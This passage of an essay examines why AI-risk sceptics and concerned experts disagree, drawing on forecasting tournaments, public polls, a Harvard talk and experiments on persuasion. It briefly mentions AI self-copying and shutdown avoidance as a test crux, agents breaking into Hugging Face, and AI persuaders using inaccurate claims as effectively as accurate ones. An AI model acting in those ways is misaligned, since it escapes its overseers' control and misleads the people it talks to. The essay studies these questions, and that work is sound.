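| Chance that AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Neither group changed its estimates much, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. To go from a probability of 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The median sceptic's change over the eight weeks corresponds to evidence only 1.2 times as likely.

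Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work this century. FRI found that they disagreed about how long AI would then take to go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the example of the large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived.

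The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the answer to even one of the best questions would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two sides. FRI points out that this is partly inevitable, because if both sides had expected some event before 2030 to bring them together, they would already have disagreed less.

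Public debate seems to divide in a similar way. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. It then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones to find the premises on which each pair first disagreed. Claims about current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of these basic disagreements. Causal claims and forecasts together made up 39% of the premises and 66% of the disagreements. Values accounted for 11%. Podcast guests don't represent everyone with a view, and they may leave their values unstated, although the models also tried to recover unstated premises. The agreement with FRI's much smaller study is still some reason to trust both.

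The Forecasting Research Institute now also tracks opinion over time. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered a question from summer 2025 for a second time. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round, which asked the same three groups how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Repeated surveys can show whether people change their minds, but not whether an argument changed them, because AI itself changes between surveys.

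### The public and an audience at Harvard

Other researchers tested single arguments on people who had not signed up for weeks of debate. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, the research group AI Impacts describes four polls of about 570 Americans in all. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of 11 arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and 65% did not change it. The average rose by only about 1.3%.

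One of the 11 arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Some were presumably rating how convincing the claim about music was. Other ratings are harder to explain. For example, one person gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Asking people whether they find an argument convincing is therefore a poor way to learn whether it gave them a reason to change their minds.

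The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader of the results suggested that this was because it told people that experts put the risk at around 5%. The average person in the polls had started at 24%, so if she trusts the experts, she should lower her estimate. But someone who thinks the risk is one in a million could correctly respond to the same argument by raising theirs.

A public talk had a larger effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin raised counterarguments and questions for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI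 companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

Few of these people were sceptics in FRI's sense, and they had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title. There was no comparison group, and the two men who ran the event also wrote the study. The most interesting result is that nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

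People's familiarity with the subject had no significant relation to their estimates before the talk. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates. If the experts had already heard the arguments and taken them into account, and the arguments are as strong as the newcomers found them, one would expect the experts to have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps the newcomers overreacted to a case they had just heard for the first time, though ten experts are too few to settle it.

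### What a failure to persuade shows

Whether FRI's sceptics resisted the argument depends on what it was supposed to show. Chappell's modest argument needs about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the median sceptic already accepted 0.12%, though over a longer period than Chappell has in mind. At that probability, a precaution can be worth taking even if it removes only a small part of the risk. Many of the sceptics found their own figures worryingly high. The sceptics did resist the claim that the risk is about 20%. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.9 and denial a credence of at most 0.1, the median sceptic denied that the catastrophe would happen by 2100, and the median member of the concerned group suspended judgement.

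A commenter on FRI's post goes further, saying that if an argument fails to move a group of smart people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. He would have thought better of the argument if the superforecasters had raised their estimates even to 1% or 2%.

The sign is weaker because FRI recruited the sceptics for their disagreement, so even a good argument might well have failed to persuade them. Suppose a good argument had a 50% chance of failing with such people and a bad one a 90% chance. Someone who began by thinking the argument equally likely to be good or bad should then, after it failed, put the chance that it is bad at 64%. If a good argument had only a 10% chance of failing, and a bad one still 90%, that figure would be 90%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were not chosen for their doubts about AI, and they didn't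 change their views much either, which gives the commenter some further support.

But if he is right that failing to persuade capable opponents shows that an argument is weak, the sceptics' arguments are weak too. The sceptics had eight weeks to persuade 11 experts that the risk was near 0.1%, and the median expert ended at 20%. The results count against any claim to have a knockdown argument for either figure, but they don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

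Superforecasters did badly at forecasting AI progress, but being wrong about this does not show that the sceptics were irrational. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard that year. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who forecast more accurately did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

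The sceptics also told FRI that theoretical arguments for AI risk did not persuade them, but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. This makes it possible to test their rationality later, because a sceptic who sees the demonstration she asked for and keeps her estimate at 0.12% should be able to explain why to the others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gave a demonstration of roughly this kind, although the break-in does not by itself show that they could copy themselves or avoid shutdown.

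These estimates may be less reliable than they look. In a separate survey of the public for the tournament, people gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as one in 1,000, instead of percentages. One commenter wondered whether high expert estimates were partly due to how the question was asked. An FRI employee thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who mostly had views already, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one could matter.

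If both sides were rational, they may have begun with different background beliefs. Suppose one person initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% and another puts it at 4.8%. Both judge the same arguments and evidence to be five times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The first person's estimate rises to 0.1% and the second's to 20%. They agree about the strength of the evidence, and more of the same evidence would raise both estimates but leave the ratio between their odds unchanged.

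This fits what FRI found, but "different evidence" isn't quite the right description, because the sceptics know that large mammals died out and the concerned group knows that the world usually changes slowly. They differ over which fact is the better guide to AI. Permissivists can say that both choices are rational, while defenders of uniqueness have to say that at least one group is weighing the history badly.

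The sceptics were also more doubtful of theoretical arguments with several steps. The commenter who was unimpressed by the concerned group defends this attitude on the grounds that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that philosophy is full of plausible arguments that convince their authors and hardly anyone else. Someone who has seen many such arguments fail has a reason to distrust the next one, even if she can't find the mistake in it.

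She still has to decide how much to distrust the argument. Suppose the risk is 20% if the argument is right and zero if it is wrong. If she puts the risk at 0.12%, she is giving the argument only a 0.6% chance of being right, which is very low for an argument she has not refuted after 80 hours of scrutiny. A general distrust of long arguments could reasonably lower her estimate from 20% to 5% or 2%, but to reach 0.12% she also needs specific objections to this one. The sceptics had some, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

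The sceptics' own case may also not be much shorter. Across all the topics that Koçak and colleagues examined, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Another commenter on FRI's post thinks that worried people need longer arguments because they predict a break with the past, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has happened before. That may be why the concerned group used longer arguments, but it doesn't make those arguments more reliable.

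People seldom change their minds completely in this kind of project, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had shifted its beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory. So the persistence of both the sceptics and the concerned group is less peculiar to AI than it may seem.

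### Who stays to hear the whole argument

People who worry about AI often say that sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments, and there is some evidence for this. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many highly skilled researchers knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Field thinks this lack of knowledge affects how they judge the risk.

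The economist Philip Trammell warns against this inference in his essay *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* People who find the early steps of an argument unconvincing tend to stop there, so those who reach the end are mostly those who agreed along the way. For example, suppose 1,000 equally capable people start reading an argument with four steps, and at each step 40% of the remaining readers find it implausible and give up. About 130 people finish and accept the conclusion. A survey would then show that everyone who fully engaged with the argument agrees with it, even though 87% of the people who started reading it rejected it.

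Field's result is what we would expect if ignorance makes researchers complacent, but also if researchers who find the worry implausible don't bother to read about it. We can't easily separate these explanations with a survey taken at one time.

This selection makes agreement among the people who stayed weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it would have occurred whether or not the argument was sound. It does not show that the argument is bad, since people who find biology unconvincing also tend not to become biologists. Nor does it show that the people who dropped out were right, since someone who stopped at the first step may have made a mistake that further reading would have corrected.

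One way to reduce the problem is to present the argument to people whether or not they want to hear it. FRI came closest to this, since its sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours. They still disagreed, which counts against the claim that sceptics would change their minds if they engaged with the argument. AI Impacts also gave its arguments to people who had not sought them out, and found a very small average effect. The Harvard audience, which had sought out the argument, changed its views more.

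Selection also affected the tournament's experts. A commenter reports that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the near future, for which it often works well to expect little change. The gap between the groups may therefore partly reflect who was in each group rather than what the evidence supports.

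### What successful persuasion shows

If an argument's failure to persuade people is weak evidence about its merit, its success may be too. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on topics other than AI risk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again.

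The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted very well how much people changed their views.

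People would be right to change their minds more after hearing more claims if those claims gave them more evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the claims were true, and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. So a speaker's success in persuading listeners is poor evidence that the speaker's premises were true. A listener who had no reason to distrust her partner may still have been rational to believe what she heard, even if the argument did not establish its conclusion.

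The same team notes that other researchers have used AI conversations both to talk people out of conspiracy theories and to talk them into such theories. The conversations can't have moved people towards the truth in both cases. Evidence can still help change people's minds. According to *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, conversations that answered people's own reasons with facts durably reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. But a change of mind looks much the same whether or not it was right, so we have to check the facts to find out.

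None of these experiments concerned AI risk, and agreeing with a policy is different from estimating the probability of extinction. But they are relevant to interpreting the Harvard result. A fluent speaker who knows the subject can present an hour of material that newcomers can't check. Whether or not the speaker is right, the newcomers may leave more worried and more confident, as the Harvard audience did.

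The effects also faded. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience only on the day. Even a lasting change would not show that the argument was good, because people can remember a conclusion long after they have forgotten how weak the case for it was.

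Persuasion is a better test of an argument when the audience also hears the other side, as in van Inwagen's imagined debate before neutral listeners. AI Impacts accidentally ran a similar test. In its first poll, which listed counterarguments with each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk and seven raised them. When the group removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The first poll had only 40 participants, and nobody checked whether the counterarguments were better than the arguments they answered.
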